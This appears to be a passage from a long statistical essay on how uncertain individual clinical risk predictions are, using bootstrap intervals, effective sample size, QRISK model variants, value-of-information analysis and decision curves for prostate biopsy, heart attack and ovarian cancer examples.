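The bootstrap imitates a second study by resampling the patients in the first. For the EAU's table, a computer would pick one of the 104 men at random, put him back, and repeat this until it had made 104 picks. Some men would be picked two or three times and others not at all. The computer would count the cancers in this new sample, then repeat the whole process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the samples would contain between 3 and 14 cancers, a risk of 2.9% to 13.5%. The man's estimated risk would be above 10% in about 18% of the samples.

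With a full risk model, the computer rebuilds the model in each new sample, including the choice of variables, and applies each version to the same patient, so a thousand samples give a thousand estimates of his risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) like the bootstrap because it works with any kind of model, though it can be slow with large data sets or deep learning (*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*).

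A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible risk was before the data were seen, and uses the data to update it. Suppose the prior treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 8 cancers in 104 men, the mean risk is 8.5%, and there is a 27% chance that the risk is above 10%. This is a probability for the risk itself, whereas the bootstrap's 18% is how often resampled data would give an estimate above 10%. But the 27% depends on the prior, and this prior is unrealistic because it treats a 90% risk as no less plausible than a 5% risk for a man with a clear scan.

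*Estimating uncertainty when providing individual cardiovascular risk predictions* (2024) suggests using Bayesian results to give the chance that a patient's risk is below a treatment threshold. It warns that these figures reflect only sampling error, not any bias in the model.

Few calculators show an interval around their estimate, but CRASH, a calculator for head injuries, does. Riley and colleagues entered an imaginary 54-year-old and got a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval of 48% to 69%. Most developers publish only an equation, which isn't enough to work out the interval. Researchers who test such a model on new patients can still put an interval around the observed rate among people with the same prediction. In a breast cancer example from the same paper, the interval for patients with a predicted 20% risk of recurrence was about 25% to 45%.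 It excludes the prediction, which suggests the model is miscalibrated, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Fifty patients or 5,000

Riley and colleagues show how much sample size matters by simulating a population in which half of the people have the outcome. They developed models from samples of 50, 100, 385, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 people. Each model could use one variable that predicts the outcome and ten that are unrelated to it. For nine imaginary patients with true risks from 10% to 90%, the researchers drew 1,000 estimates from each model's uncertainty distribution. With the small samples, the estimates for a single patient could cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. The range narrowed as the samples grew.

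The same thing happens with real data, not only in a test as harsh as one with ten useless variables and 50 people. Riley and colleagues built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, using the same method and eight candidate variables for both. One used all 40,830 patients in a large trial, of whom 2,851 died. The other used a random 500 of them, of whom 35 died. They then rebuilt each model 10,000 times by bootstrap and used the rebuilt models to estimate the risk of the same five patients.

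The intervals from the small model were much wider. One patient had an estimated risk of 24%, with an interval of about 8% to 58%. Whether this uncertainty affects the decision depends on the threshold. If a treatment is worth having at any risk above 5%, he should have it wherever in the interval his true risk lies. If the threshold is 30%, his true risk could plausibly be on either side of it.

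The usual minimum sample sizes don't prevent this. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* uses the example of a model of breast cancer recurrence, for which a standard calculation gives a minimum of 355 patients. Narrowing the intervals around individual risk estimates to a target width of 20 percentage points requires 920 patients.

### How many patients like him

Doctors often explain a risk by saying what would happen to "100 people like you". Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, turn the uncertainty of a prediction into a number of this kind. They consider how many patients with exactly the same characteristics researchers would have to follow to pin down the risk as precisely as the model does. For a predicted risk p, the answer is:

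effective sample size = p × (1 − p) ÷ variance of the prediction

For the EAU's table, the effective sample size is the number of men in the same group, which is 104 for the man with the 8% risk. For the heart attack patient with the interval of 8% to 58%, the formula gives about 11, although the model used 500 patients.

Patients with unusual characteristics tend to have the lowest effective sample sizes. In one of the paper's examples, only 28 of 1,214 heart attack patients arrived in shock. For these patients, a model using age and shock had effective sample sizes of 22 to 56. A larger effective sample size does not prove that a prediction is better, because leaving shock out of the model would raise the effective sample size but discard one of the strongest signs that a patient may die.

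Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to machine learning in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*. They built five models of 30-day mortality from the same 23,034 American heart attack patients and the same candidate variables.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (regression that shrinks weak effects) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
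| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

All five models ranked patients from other countries about equally well, with AUCs of 0.82 or 0.83. AUC alone therefore gives no reason to avoid the random forest, although half of its predictions rest on the equivalent of four patients or fewer. The random forest may be an unfair example, because the researchers ran it with default settings to save computing time but tuned three of the other models.

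The highest effective sample size for logistic regression, 63,125, is nearly three times the number of patients in the study. It occurs when the predicted risk is close to zero, because the equation allows the estimate to vary little there. The measure therefore relies heavily on the model being correct. If the equation is wrong about people at very low risk, their estimates will be wrong even with an effective sample size this large.

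### When another model gives another answer

QRISK is a calculator that British doctors use to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Under English guidelines, a patient is eligible for a statin once that chance reaches 10%. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, built six versions of the calculator, A to F, from the records of 3.9 million people. Version A had the same variables as QRISK2, which doctors were then using. Later versions added others, such as alcohol abuse, region and calendar year. Where a measurement was missing, version F also used a more realistic value instead of the average that the calculator fills in.

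Sampling error was very small because there were so many patients. For women with a risk between 9% and 10% in version A, the average confidence interval was 9.1% to 9.9%. But when the researchers calculated the same women's risks with version F, the middle 95% ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%. Changing the version moved many patients across the statin threshold.

| Risk in version A | Direction of crossing in version F | Women | Men |
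|---|---|---|---|
| 8% to 9% | Up to 10% or more | 18% | 17% |
| 9% to 10% | Up to 10% or more | 29% | 29% |
| 10% to 11% | Down below 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 12% to 13% | Down below 10% | 32% | 33% |
| 14% to 15% | Down below 10% | 17% | 16% |

The usual measure of ranking barely moved, from 0.86 to 0.87 for women and from 0.84 to 0.85 for men.

Calendar year made the most difference. The rate of heart attacks and strokes fell by about 4% a year between 1998 and 2015, so a model that pools all those years overestimates the risk of recent patients. Among people registered with a doctor in January 2016, 57% of those at or above the threshold in version A would fall below it in version F, which amounts to 3.8 million people across England. Pate and colleagues call for more research into how much of the trend is explained by statins and changes in record-keeping.

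This is a different problem from a wide bootstrap interval. If risks have fallen, version A's predictions are too high for today's patients, and the remedy is to correct them. Other differences between models are harder to resolve. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* reports that QRISK3 predictions also changed substantially once researchers allowed for differences between medical practices.

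Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, compared the two kinds of uncertainty. They estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant in 100 patients, using 594 reasonable ways to build a model. These differed in the statistical method, how doctors measured the tumour, how the researchers handled missing data, and which of three hospitals supplied the patients. They used each way to build a model on each of 100 random samples, which made 59,400 models.

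When only the sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 patients per model and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the average span was still 39 points with 10,000 patients. The researchers also counted how often a model placed a patient on the opposite side of a 10% risk threshold from the majority of models. With more patients, this fell from 6% to 1% when only the sample varied, but only from 12% to 11% when everything varied.

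Most of the larger data set was synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients, but the general result is believable. A bootstrap interval assumes that the researchers would make the same choices again, so it can be narrow even when the true uncertainty is large. A deeper difficulty is what philosophers call the reference class problem. The man with the clear scan belongs to the group of men with his scan result and PSA density, but also to narrower groups defined by his age or his brothers' health. Each group has its own rate of cancer, and none of these rates is uniquely his risk.

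### Why only the mean counts

Under expected utility theory, a man with an estimated risk of 8% should make the same decision however uncertain that estimate is, provided that he must choose now between biopsy and waiting.

With the benefit B and harm H from the theory section, the gain from having a biopsy at risk p is:

p × B − (1 − p) × H = p × (B + H) − H

This is a straight line in p, so its average over several possible risks equals its value at the mean risk, and only the mean of the distribution matters. Vickers's values of 0.45 for B and 0.05 for H give a threshold of 10%. If there is a 60% chance that the man's risk is 4% and a 40% chance that it is 14%, his mean risk is 8%.

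| Possible risk | Chance that it applies | Gain from biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.6 | −0.030 |
| 14% | 0.4 | +0.020 |
| Average | | −0.010 |

At a certain 8%, the gain is also −0.010, as in the theory section. He should wait in both cases.

Counting men gives the same result. Of 1,000 men in his position, about 600 have a 4% risk and 400 have a 14% risk, so 24 + 56 = 80 of them have high-grade cancer. Among 1,000 men whose risk is known to be 8%, 80 also have high-grade cancer. If nobody can tell the 600 from the 400, any policy does the same good and harm in both groups of 1,000.

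In the lecture slides *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, Steyerberg (2026) raises a question for further research: can uncertainty about a risk change which decision is best, perhaps when losses are asymmetric? Asymmetry alone isn't enough to make uncertainty change the decision. In this example, a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and the best decision is still the same with or without the spread.

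Even if some cancers are more dangerous than others, the decision can still be made by comparing the man's mean risk with the threshold, as long as B, the benefit of finding a cancer, is averaged over the men who have cancer. Suppose the men with a 14% risk also tend to have more dangerous cancers, so that B is 0.70 for them and 0.45 for the rest. These men would have 56 of the 80 cancers, so the average B is 0.625 and the threshold is 7.4%. The man's 8% risk is above the threshold, so he should have a biopsy, which has an average gain of about 0.004.

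Barreñada and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think it is enough for a model to improve results across a population, and that we may have to accept opposite advice for the same patient from two equally useful models.

### Is it 5.1% or 4.7%?

If a decision depends only on a patient's mean risk, that mean has to be estimated correctly. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or higher. His risk is 5.1% according to the equation of a logistic regression model, so he should have the biopsy. But the mean of his bootstrap distribution is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. They consider the 4.7% more accurate because it accounts for uncertainty in the model's coefficients.

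The two can differ because a logistic model adds up a score and then converts it to a probability along an S-shaped curve. Averaging the scores and then converting gives a different answer from converting each score and then averaging. Suppose the man's score is equally likely to be 0.7 above or 0.7 below the score that corresponds to a 5.1% risk. His risk is then either 9.8% or 2.6%, and the mean is 6.2%. The curve bends upwards below 50%, so uncertainty about the score raises the mean risk there.

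In the published example the mean went down, so the curve can't be the whole explanation. The median of the distribution is only 4.3%, so more than half of the rebuilt models gave this man a lower risk than the original did. The bend in the curve raised the mean above the median, but not back to the original estimate. The lower risks are probably due to overfitting, because a model rebuilt on resampled patients picks up extra chance patterns, which tends to push high predictions higher and low ones lower.

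That makes the 4.7% less convincing. The bootstrap is commonly used to correct an estimate for bias, on the reasoning that the resamples relate to the study as the study relates to the population. If the rebuilt models average 0.4 points below the original, the original is probably about 0.4 points below the truth. The corrected risk would be 5.5%, and the man should have the biopsy after all. This correction is rough, and a Bayesian model with a sensible prior would estimate the mean better, but the example doesn't establish that 4.7% is the better figure.

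A wrong choice does little harm when a patient's true risk is close to their threshold. For people with a 5% threshold, doing biopsies on 1,000 men whose true risk is 4.7% is about as bad as missing three cancers, and sparing 1,000 men whose true risk is 5.1% is about as bad as missing one. Riley and colleagues also say that a wrong choice matters little near the threshold, which is where the advice is most likely to change.

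### When the spread does matter

If the man could find out whether his risk is 4% or 14% before deciding, he would wait at 4% and have the biopsy at 14%. There is a 40% chance that his risk is 14%, in which case the biopsy would gain him 0.020 over waiting. The value of the information, meaning the expected gain from learning more before he decides, is therefore 0.4 × 0.020, or 0.008. If his risk were certain to be 8%, there would be nothing more to learn about it, and the value would be zero.

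A perfect test's value of 0.008 is about a sixth of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, so the test would be worth having if it were less than about a sixth as unpleasant as the biopsy. Böttcher and Felder's figure for the burden of a blood test is 1% of B, or 0.0045, which would leave a small net benefit. But a real test would make mistakes, and if it classified 80% of the men in each group correctly, its value would fall to 0.0028, which is less than the burden of the blood test.

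Which test could settle the doubt about a man's risk depends on where the doubt comes from. If men with a certain marker have a 14% risk and men without it have a 4% risk, he can have the marker measured. But if the doubt comes from having only 104 men in the table, no test on him will settle it, and someone has to study more men. He could wait for the results, since low-risk men who put off biopsy keep coming back for tests anyway.

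Further tests can be useful even when the 8% estimate is precise. A perfect test for the cancer itself would be worth 0.08 × 0.45, or 0.036, regardless of that precision, because it would find the 8 men in 100 who need treatment. The interval around the estimate shows only how well researchers know the rate in a group, so it can't be used to judge how easily a new test could separate the men with cancer from those without.

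Riley and colleagues suggest looking at how much of a patient's distribution lies on each side of the threshold. A 60% to 40% split might be a reason to gather more information. They cite a study of chemotherapy patients by Fanconi and colleagues, who proposed getting more information about anyone whose interval included the 20% threshold. This is a reasonable way to pick out candidates, but it ignores how far the possible risks are from the threshold. If the man's risk were 9% with a chance of 0.6 and 11% with a chance of 0.4, the split would be the same as before, but knowing his true risk would be worth only 0.002, a quarter as much.

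Another of their examples is a man with an estimated risk of 0.5% and an interval of 0.1% to 10%. He might be satisfied that the risk is low if he is 85 and in poor health, but if he is 40 and healthy, he might worry that it could be as high as 10% and want more information. That fits the theory, since the younger man has more to gain from finding a cancer. Because the interval is lopsided, the mean risk could easily be about 2%, four times the quoted estimate.

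### Rules that respond to the spread

Many people dislike unknown probabilities. They would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix, even when they can choose which colour wins. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and expected utility theory does not allow for it.

*Treatment decisions under ambiguity* (Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2013) shows how ambiguity aversion changes the treatment threshold. It makes people readier to accept treatment when the doubt is about whether the patient has the disease, which lowers the threshold, but less ready when the doubt is about how well the treatment works, which raises it.

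In the biopsy example, the man's expected utility is 0.065 lower at a 14% risk than at a 4% risk if he waits, but only 0.015 lower if he has the biopsy. Because his expected utility depends much less on the true risk if he has the biopsy, he has an extra reason to choose it if he dislikes ambiguity. In effect, he gives the higher risk more weight than its probability. If he treats the 0.4 chance of a 14% risk as though it were 0.5, he acts as if his risk were 9%. He would choose the biopsy if he treated that chance as more than 0.6.

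Now suppose that his risk is known but the benefit of finding a cancer is either 0.30 or 0.60, depending on how well treatment works. At the average benefit of 0.45, the threshold is 10%. Someone who considers only the lower benefit has a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 0.35, or 14%. A man considering prostate biopsy is usually unsure of both his risk and the benefit, so it isn't obvious whether ambiguity aversion should make him more or less willing to have one.

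The economist Charles Manski favours another rule, minimax regret, for cases where nobody can put credible probabilities on the possible risks. Regret is how much worse the chosen option is than the better one, given the true risk, and the rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. The man's regret is at most 0.020 if he waits (when his risk is 14%) and at most 0.030 if he has the biopsy (when his risk is 4%), so he waits. More generally, the rule amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the threshold.

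| Rule | Figure to compare with the 10% threshold | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Mean, 8% | Wait |
| Minimax regret | Midpoint, 9% | Wait |
| Worst case (extreme ambiguity aversion) | Upper end, 14% | Biopsy |

Intervals for low risks usually stretch further upwards than downwards, so the midpoint tends to be above the mean. Minimax regret then in effect lowers the threshold. A man with a threshold of 8.5% would wait under expected utility but have the biopsy under minimax regret. For a group of such men, the rule can recommend a biopsy for only some of them. Doing a biopsy on 40% limits the largest possible regret per man to 0.012. Manski defends this kind of diversification for public policy, though it is hard to imagine a doctor offering it to a patient.

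Both rules have awkward consequences. Under minimax regret, the advice can depend on whether the statistician reports a 95% or a 99% interval, because the midpoint changes. Someone who goes by the worst case would have a biopsy in all 1,000 imaginary cases. That means 920 unnecessary biopsies for 80 cancers, or 11.5 per cancer, when by his own values he would accept at most 9. Many people are averse to ambiguity, and doctors should expect to encounter this, but the case for building it into a threshold is weak when reasonable probabilities are available. Minimax regret is easier to defend when they aren't, for instance with a new disease.

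### Whether to tell the patient

Riley and colleagues want every risk model to be accompanied by a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. Developers, regulators and guideline panels could then see which models rest on too little data, and for which patients. In the chemotherapy study, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for others, which a single risk estimate for each patient would not have shown. Riley and colleagues also think that doctors should answer patients who ask how sure they are.

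Most of the members of the public who advised them agreed, saying they would want to know the uncertainty in their own prediction. A representative of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's figure of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it was. This person called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty, but accepted that some wouldn't want to hear about it and asked whether it matters when only one treatment is available. People who join advisory groups probably want more information than most, and how they would react may differ from what they said they would want.

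*Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, goes further, as its title indicates. It recommends newer techniques such as conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of patients to work out how wide a range of answers must be to include the truth a chosen proportion of the time. In 2021, Kompa, Snoek and Beam made the related proposal that software should withhold a prediction that is too uncertain, so that the doctor looks for a second opinion. This helps if a better opinion is available, but otherwise the patient still has to choose, and the doctor's unaided guess may be less accurate than the withheld prediction.

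Michael Kattan and Thomas Gerds, who work on medical risk models, oppose intervals for individual predictions, mainly because they are hard to interpret. A patient who hears that 30 in 100 people like him will die within five years already knows that his own fate is uncertain. Telling him that the 30 might be 20 or 45 adds a second uncertainty, which he may not be able to tell apart from the first. The linearity argument supports their position whenever he has to choose at once, because the interval should not change his choice.

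The evidence on how patients respond partly supports both sides. In the studies that Thomassen and colleagues cite in their 2023 paper, confidence intervals had little effect on how large patients thought their risk was, but made them more worried. The small effect on perceived risk is reassuring, since patients should go by the mean. The added worry is a drawback, and it may bring no benefit to a patient with no further test to consider. According to Riley and colleagues, an earlier review by Politi, Han and Col concluded that reactions may depend on the person and on how the doctor explains the uncertainty. An international group that sets standards for decision aids advises caution for similar reasons.

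Patients may find a count of similar patients easier to grasp than an interval. Thomassen and colleagues (2025) suggest telling them that a prediction "is effectively based on X people" of similar age, sex and disease stage. This might prompt useful questions, such as whether any of those people were women. Thomassen and colleagues propose this wording for further research and did not test it on patients. Like a bootstrap interval, the count reflects only sampling error. A man who hears that his risk estimate is based on 2,500 similar patients may trust it more than he should, given how much the choice of model can change it.

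In practice, patients and doctors seldom get more than a single figure. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Gray, Page and colleagues, reviewed 130 tools already in use or publicly available. Of these, 90 expressed some uncertainty, but 68 of the 90 gave only a probability, such as a 70% risk. Of 35 papers that explained how a tool sorted patients into categories, 17 described an arbitrary cut-off.

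The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Riley and colleagues want the interval to be available, but they don't want doctors to give it to every patient by default. Doctors could use the value of information to decide when to mention it. A man whose whole interval is below his threshold has no reason to reconsider his decision, and one who must choose today should go by the mean. The interval is most useful when it includes the man's threshold and he could have another test or put off the biopsy before deciding.

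## Sampling error in decision curves: act now or study more

A clinic deciding whether to adopt a risk model has much the same problem as a man deciding about a biopsy. The model's net benefit, the number of cancers found minus a weighted number of unnecessary biopsies, is estimated from a limited sample of patients. The clinic can act on the best estimate or wait for a larger study.

### A model tested on 600 men

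Suppose researchers test a model for high-grade prostate cancer on 600 men with a raised PSA, about a quarter of whom have the disease. The model is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.76. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference of 0.0100 is equivalent to avoiding 9 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers.

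In a sample of 600, that advantage amounts to six cancers. If six more of the men who would avoid biopsy under the model had turned out to have cancer, biopsying everyone would have looked better.

In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues recommend bootstrapping a confidence interval for a difference like this at a few important thresholds. For the 600 men, the lower end of the interval at a threshold of 10% is −0.0004. The p value is 0.8 at a threshold of 7.5%, 0.058 at 10% and 0.005 at 15%. A clinic that insisted on p < 0.05 would therefore use the model for men with a threshold of 15% but not for those with a threshold of 10%.

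Vickers, Cronin and colleagues advise against drawing a band around each curve, because the curves are often so close together that bands make the plot confusing. Bands can also mislead, because a sample that happens to contain more cancers raises the net benefit of both the model and biopsying everyone, so their bands can overlap even when the difference between them is clear. Cruz and Korthauer (2024) show this in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca*, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. At a threshold of 6%, the net benefits of ADNEX and of treating everyone had a correlation of 0.98. Their bands overlapped, but the model's net benefit was higher by 0.014, with an interval of 0.009 to 0.018.

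Researchers still compare models by checking whether their bands overlap. For example, *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires* compared six models for detecting cognitive impairment in people with Parkinson's disease, and urged caution about the best one because its band overlapped the others. The caution may well be right, but only an interval for the difference between models could show that.

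### What significance would require

The table shows roughly how many men researchers would need for a good chance of a significant result in the biopsy example. The last column assumes that one model beats another by half as much as it beats biopsying everyone.

| Threshold | Model against biopsying everyone | One model against another |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,400 to 3,000 | 10,000 to 12,000 |
| 7.5% | 12,000 | 50,000 |
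| 5% | More than 250,000 | Many millions |

(A rough calculation from the interval gives a smaller figure at 10%, about 1,800 men for a 90% chance of significance, if the true difference is as large as the one observed.)

The required sample size rises because few men have a predicted risk below 5%. At that threshold, using the model and biopsying everyone lead to the same decision for nearly all the men, so the difference in net benefit is tiny. A clinic would therefore lose very little by choosing wrongly there, even though the largest studies would be needed to settle that choice.

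Picking the better strategy takes far fewer patients than showing a statistically significant difference. If the true difference in net benefit at the 10% threshold is 0.0100, a new study of 600 men has about a 97% chance of putting the model ahead, but slightly less than a 50% chance of a significant result. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025), Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues suggest planning studies by the probability of picking the better strategy, averaged over what could be true of the model given existing knowledge, or by the value of the information a study would provide. In their example, a model of deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, planning by the value of information required considerably fewer patients than the usual rules, which aim for a precise measure of calibration.

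### The case for going by the best estimate

*The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) separates the decision to adopt a model from the decision to do more research. If the costs of implementing the strategies are similar, a clinic should adopt the one with the highest expected net benefit. Uncertainty matters only when deciding whether to collect more data.

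The argument about one patient's interval also applies to a whole clinic. A doctor has to decide whether to biopsy the man who comes in tomorrow and can't wait for the next paper. If the clinic keeps biopsying everyone because the null hypothesis wasn't rejected, it keeps the strategy with the lower expected net benefit. If researchers had no other information about the model, the interval from the 600 men would imply about a 97% chance that using the model is the better choice. A clinic with 1,000 such men a year would give up the equivalent of 10 cancers found, or 90 unnecessary biopsies avoided, for every year it waited.

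A significance rule also favours whichever practice came first. If clinics already used the model and someone proposed biopsying everyone instead, the difference in the same 600 men would still not be significant, so the clinics would keep the model.

Opponents of statistical tests of net benefit still want good evidence that a model predicts something, since a model built from random noise can produce an attractive decision curve. They also accept that net benefit has to include the burden of using the model. *Pituitary volume as a permissive morphological threshold for hypothalamic-pituitary-gonadal axis activation* shows how much that burden matters. The researchers added pituitary volume to a model of whether the hormones that drive puberty had become active in a child. The change in net benefit ranged from −0.0022 to 0.0212 across six thresholds, and every interval included zero, so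 they concluded that they could not statistically confirm a benefit.

But the estimates are already informative. At a threshold of 30% the gain was 0.0037, so doctors would have to measure the gland in 270 children to identify one more correctly. If each measurement requires a scan, few would think that worthwhile, even if a huge study confirmed that gain.

### The case for stating the uncertainty

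Kerr, Marsh and Janes argued in a 2019 editorial that decision curves inform policy and that policy makers need some measure of the results' uncertainty. They did not prescribe how to use a confidence interval in every case, but they thought intervals were especially important when the current policy is to treat no one. Adopting a model then means treating people who would otherwise go untreated, whereas in the biopsy example it lets some men opt out of a procedure.

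Their opponents reply that nobody has shown a decision curve where the interval clearly led to a better decision, or explained what a policy maker should do when it includes zero. This is a good objection to using the interval to decide whether to adopt a model, but a weaker one to publishing it, because a net benefit of 0.1674 looks the same whether it comes from 60 patients or 60,000.

Cruz and Korthauer give a reason why uncertainty might affect adoption as well as research. Choosing by expected net benefit assumes that adopting a harmful model is exactly as bad as delaying one that would do as much good. A hospital may disagree, because it can't easily undo the training, the new software or the harm to patients. Cruz and Korthauer don't take a side, and their method works with either view.

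They see signs of such caution in a study of children with cancer and a fever. A model classed 834 of the children as at low risk of a bloodstream infection, but 176 (21%) still received intravenous antibiotics when they arrived. Some of this may be risk aversion, but some may also be good judgment, since the doctors could see things that the model didn't include and the study's rules required antibiotics in certain cases.

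### Putting a value on another study

To calculate what more evidence would be worth to a clinic, researchers first work out which net benefits are compatible with the data. Suppose there are only four possibilities, all equally likely:

| Possibility | Biopsy everyone | Use the model | Better strategy | Gain from switching away from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.164 | Model | 0 |
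| 2 | 0.158 | 0.170 | Model | 0 |
| 3 | 0.164 | 0.160 | Biopsy everyone | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.174 | Model | 0 |
| Average | 0.157 | 0.167 | | 0.001 |

A clinic that must choose now should use the model, which has the higher average. If it knew which row was true, it would switch in the third row and gain 0.004. There is a one in four chance of this, so the knowledge is worth 0.001 per patient. This is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

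EVPI = average of the best net benefit in each draw − best of the average net benefits

Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, do the same with 10,000 bootstrap samples. They used data from 500 American patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, with a risk threshold of 2% for more aggressive treatment. The model's net benefit was 0.0020 higher than that of treating everyone, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055. Using the model was the best strategy in 75.9% of the samples, and the EVPI was 0.0005. Across the approximately 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, the expected loss from uncertainty is equivalent to 400 missed high-risk patients or 19,600 unnecessary treatments.

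No real study gives perfect information, so in the 2024 paper Sadatsafavi and colleagues simulate a further study for each possible truth, add its results to the existing data and see which strategy then looks best. At the 2% threshold, another 1,000 patients would be worth 0.00101, out of a maximum of 0.00125. Beyond 4,000, more patients would add little.

This maximum is 2.5 times the 2022 figure, although in both analyses 43 of the 500 patients died and the model's advantage was 0.0020. The choice of prior probably explains the difference. With the model, 149 patients avoided the aggressive treatment, and two of them died. At a threshold of 2%, avoiding 49 unnecessary treatments is worth as much as identifying one patient who will die, so avoiding treatment for the other 147 is worth as much as identifying three. Subtracting the two who died leaves an advantage of one patient in 500, or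 0.0020.

The 2024 analysis treats every possible sensitivity as equally plausible beforehand, which in effect adds one death that the model caught and one that it missed. This shrinks the model's lead from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. Cruz and Korthauer suggest a prior that favours high sensitivity at low thresholds, which seems sensible because a low threshold classes most patients as high-risk.

The bootstrap can also err in the opposite direction, making the EVPI too low. At a threshold of 1%, the model spared only 13% of the 500 patients from treatment, about 65 people, and none of them died. Because the bootstrap can only reuse these patients, the model beats the strategy of treating everyone in every new sample. But zero deaths among 65 people is quite compatible with a true death rate of 3%, which would make the model harmful at this threshold. When Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2022) increased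 the sample from 250 to 500, the estimated EVPI at 1% rose rather than fell. A low EVPI from a small study may just mean that the study had too few patients whose treatment the model would change.

### The answer depends on the threshold

In the 2024 heart attack analysis, the EVPI was 0.00037 at a threshold of 1%, 0.00125 at 2%, and zero at 5% and 10%. The same 500 patients were therefore enough for a doctor with a threshold of 5% but not for one with a threshold of 2%. More research is most valuable where two strategies have nearly the same net benefit and the data can't show which is better. No settled method exists for combining the EVPIs at different thresholds into a single decision about whether to do another study.

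Cruz and Korthauer's ovarian cancer example shows the same pattern. They used data on 2,403 patients, 980 of whom had cancer, to compare ADNEX with treating everyone, treating no one and a hypothetical existing test with 81% sensitivity and 88% specificity.

| Threshold | Strategy most likely to be best | Probability that it is best |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | ADNEX | Over 99.9% |
| 41% | ADNEX | 74% |
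| 50% | Existing test | 84% |

At a risk threshold of 41%, ADNEX's net benefit was only 0.003 higher than the existing test's, with an interval of −0.014 to 0.019. Cruz and Korthauer report a 74% probability that ADNEX is better, but the interval is more consistent with about 64%. They say that a cautious decision-maker might want more data before replacing the existing test.

But the 6% threshold reflects how harmful it is to miss an ovarian cancer, while 41% is just the proportion of these patients who had cancer. If patients and doctors would choose a threshold closer to 6% than to 41%, a new study would have little doubt left to resolve. A clinic should therefore choose its threshold before deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

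### How cautious would a clinic have to be?

When a model has the highest average net benefit, the EVPI equals the expected loss from adopting it and turning out to be wrong. The expected loss from *not* adopting it is its average advantage plus the EVPI. The second loss divided by the first is how many times worse a clinic would have to consider a loss from wrongly adopting the model than an equal loss from wrongly delaying it for waiting to make sense.

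| Example | Average advantage | EVPI | How many times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate biopsy, 600 men, threshold 10% | 0.0100 | About 0.00006 | Over 150 |
| Heart attack (2022 analysis), threshold 2% | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Ovarian cancer, threshold 41% | 0.003 | About 0.002 | About 2.5 |

The first and third EVPIs are approximations calculated from the intervals. Moderate caution would justify waiting in the ovarian example, but no ordinary degree of caution would justify it in the biopsy example, even though the biopsy result is not statistically significant. A p value doesn't show this difference because it doesn't measure how much the clinic could lose.

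A clinic might also favor current practice because new models often perform worse than hoped, and it can include that experience in the prior. If it expects the typical new model to do about as well as biopsying everyone, the estimated advantage shrinks but stays positive, so the model is still the better choice. Only evidence that similar models usually do worse than biopsying everyone could reverse the decision. Such evidence may exist for prostate calculators, since neither of the two that Nam and colleagues tested beat biopsying everyone at thresholds below 30%.

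### Whether waiting is an option

For an individual patient, waiting usually means getting the current treatment. A health service can postpone a change, but every patient it sees in the meantime misses any benefit the change would bring. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 men a year, expects to use the model for ten years and faces the four possibilities in the earlier table. Suppose also that a study would cost nothing and show which possibility is true.

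| Plan | Benefit over ten years, in cancers found |
|---|---|
| Wait two years for the study, then choose | 88 |
| Adopt the model now, permanently | 100 |
| Wait six months for the study, then choose | 104.5 |
| Adopt now, and reconsider after a two-year study | 108 |

If the clinic can reverse its decision, acting now and studying at the same time is best. If adopting the model would be permanent, waiting is better only if the study takes less than about 11 months. So expected utility theory can itself recommend waiting, but only when the decision is irreversible and the study is quick, and a wide interval alone is not enough.

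Regulators of new health technologies have a similar choice. Cruz and Korthauer describe "approval with research", which lets doctors use a technology while researchers study it, and approval "only in research", which restricts it to studies. Restricting it may be better if the costs can't be recovered, or if approval would discourage the research. A biopsy model is hard to study once a clinic follows it, because men below the threshold no longer have biopsies and researchers can't immediately count the cancers it misses. They would have to follow these men for years or persuade some of them to have a biopsy anyway.

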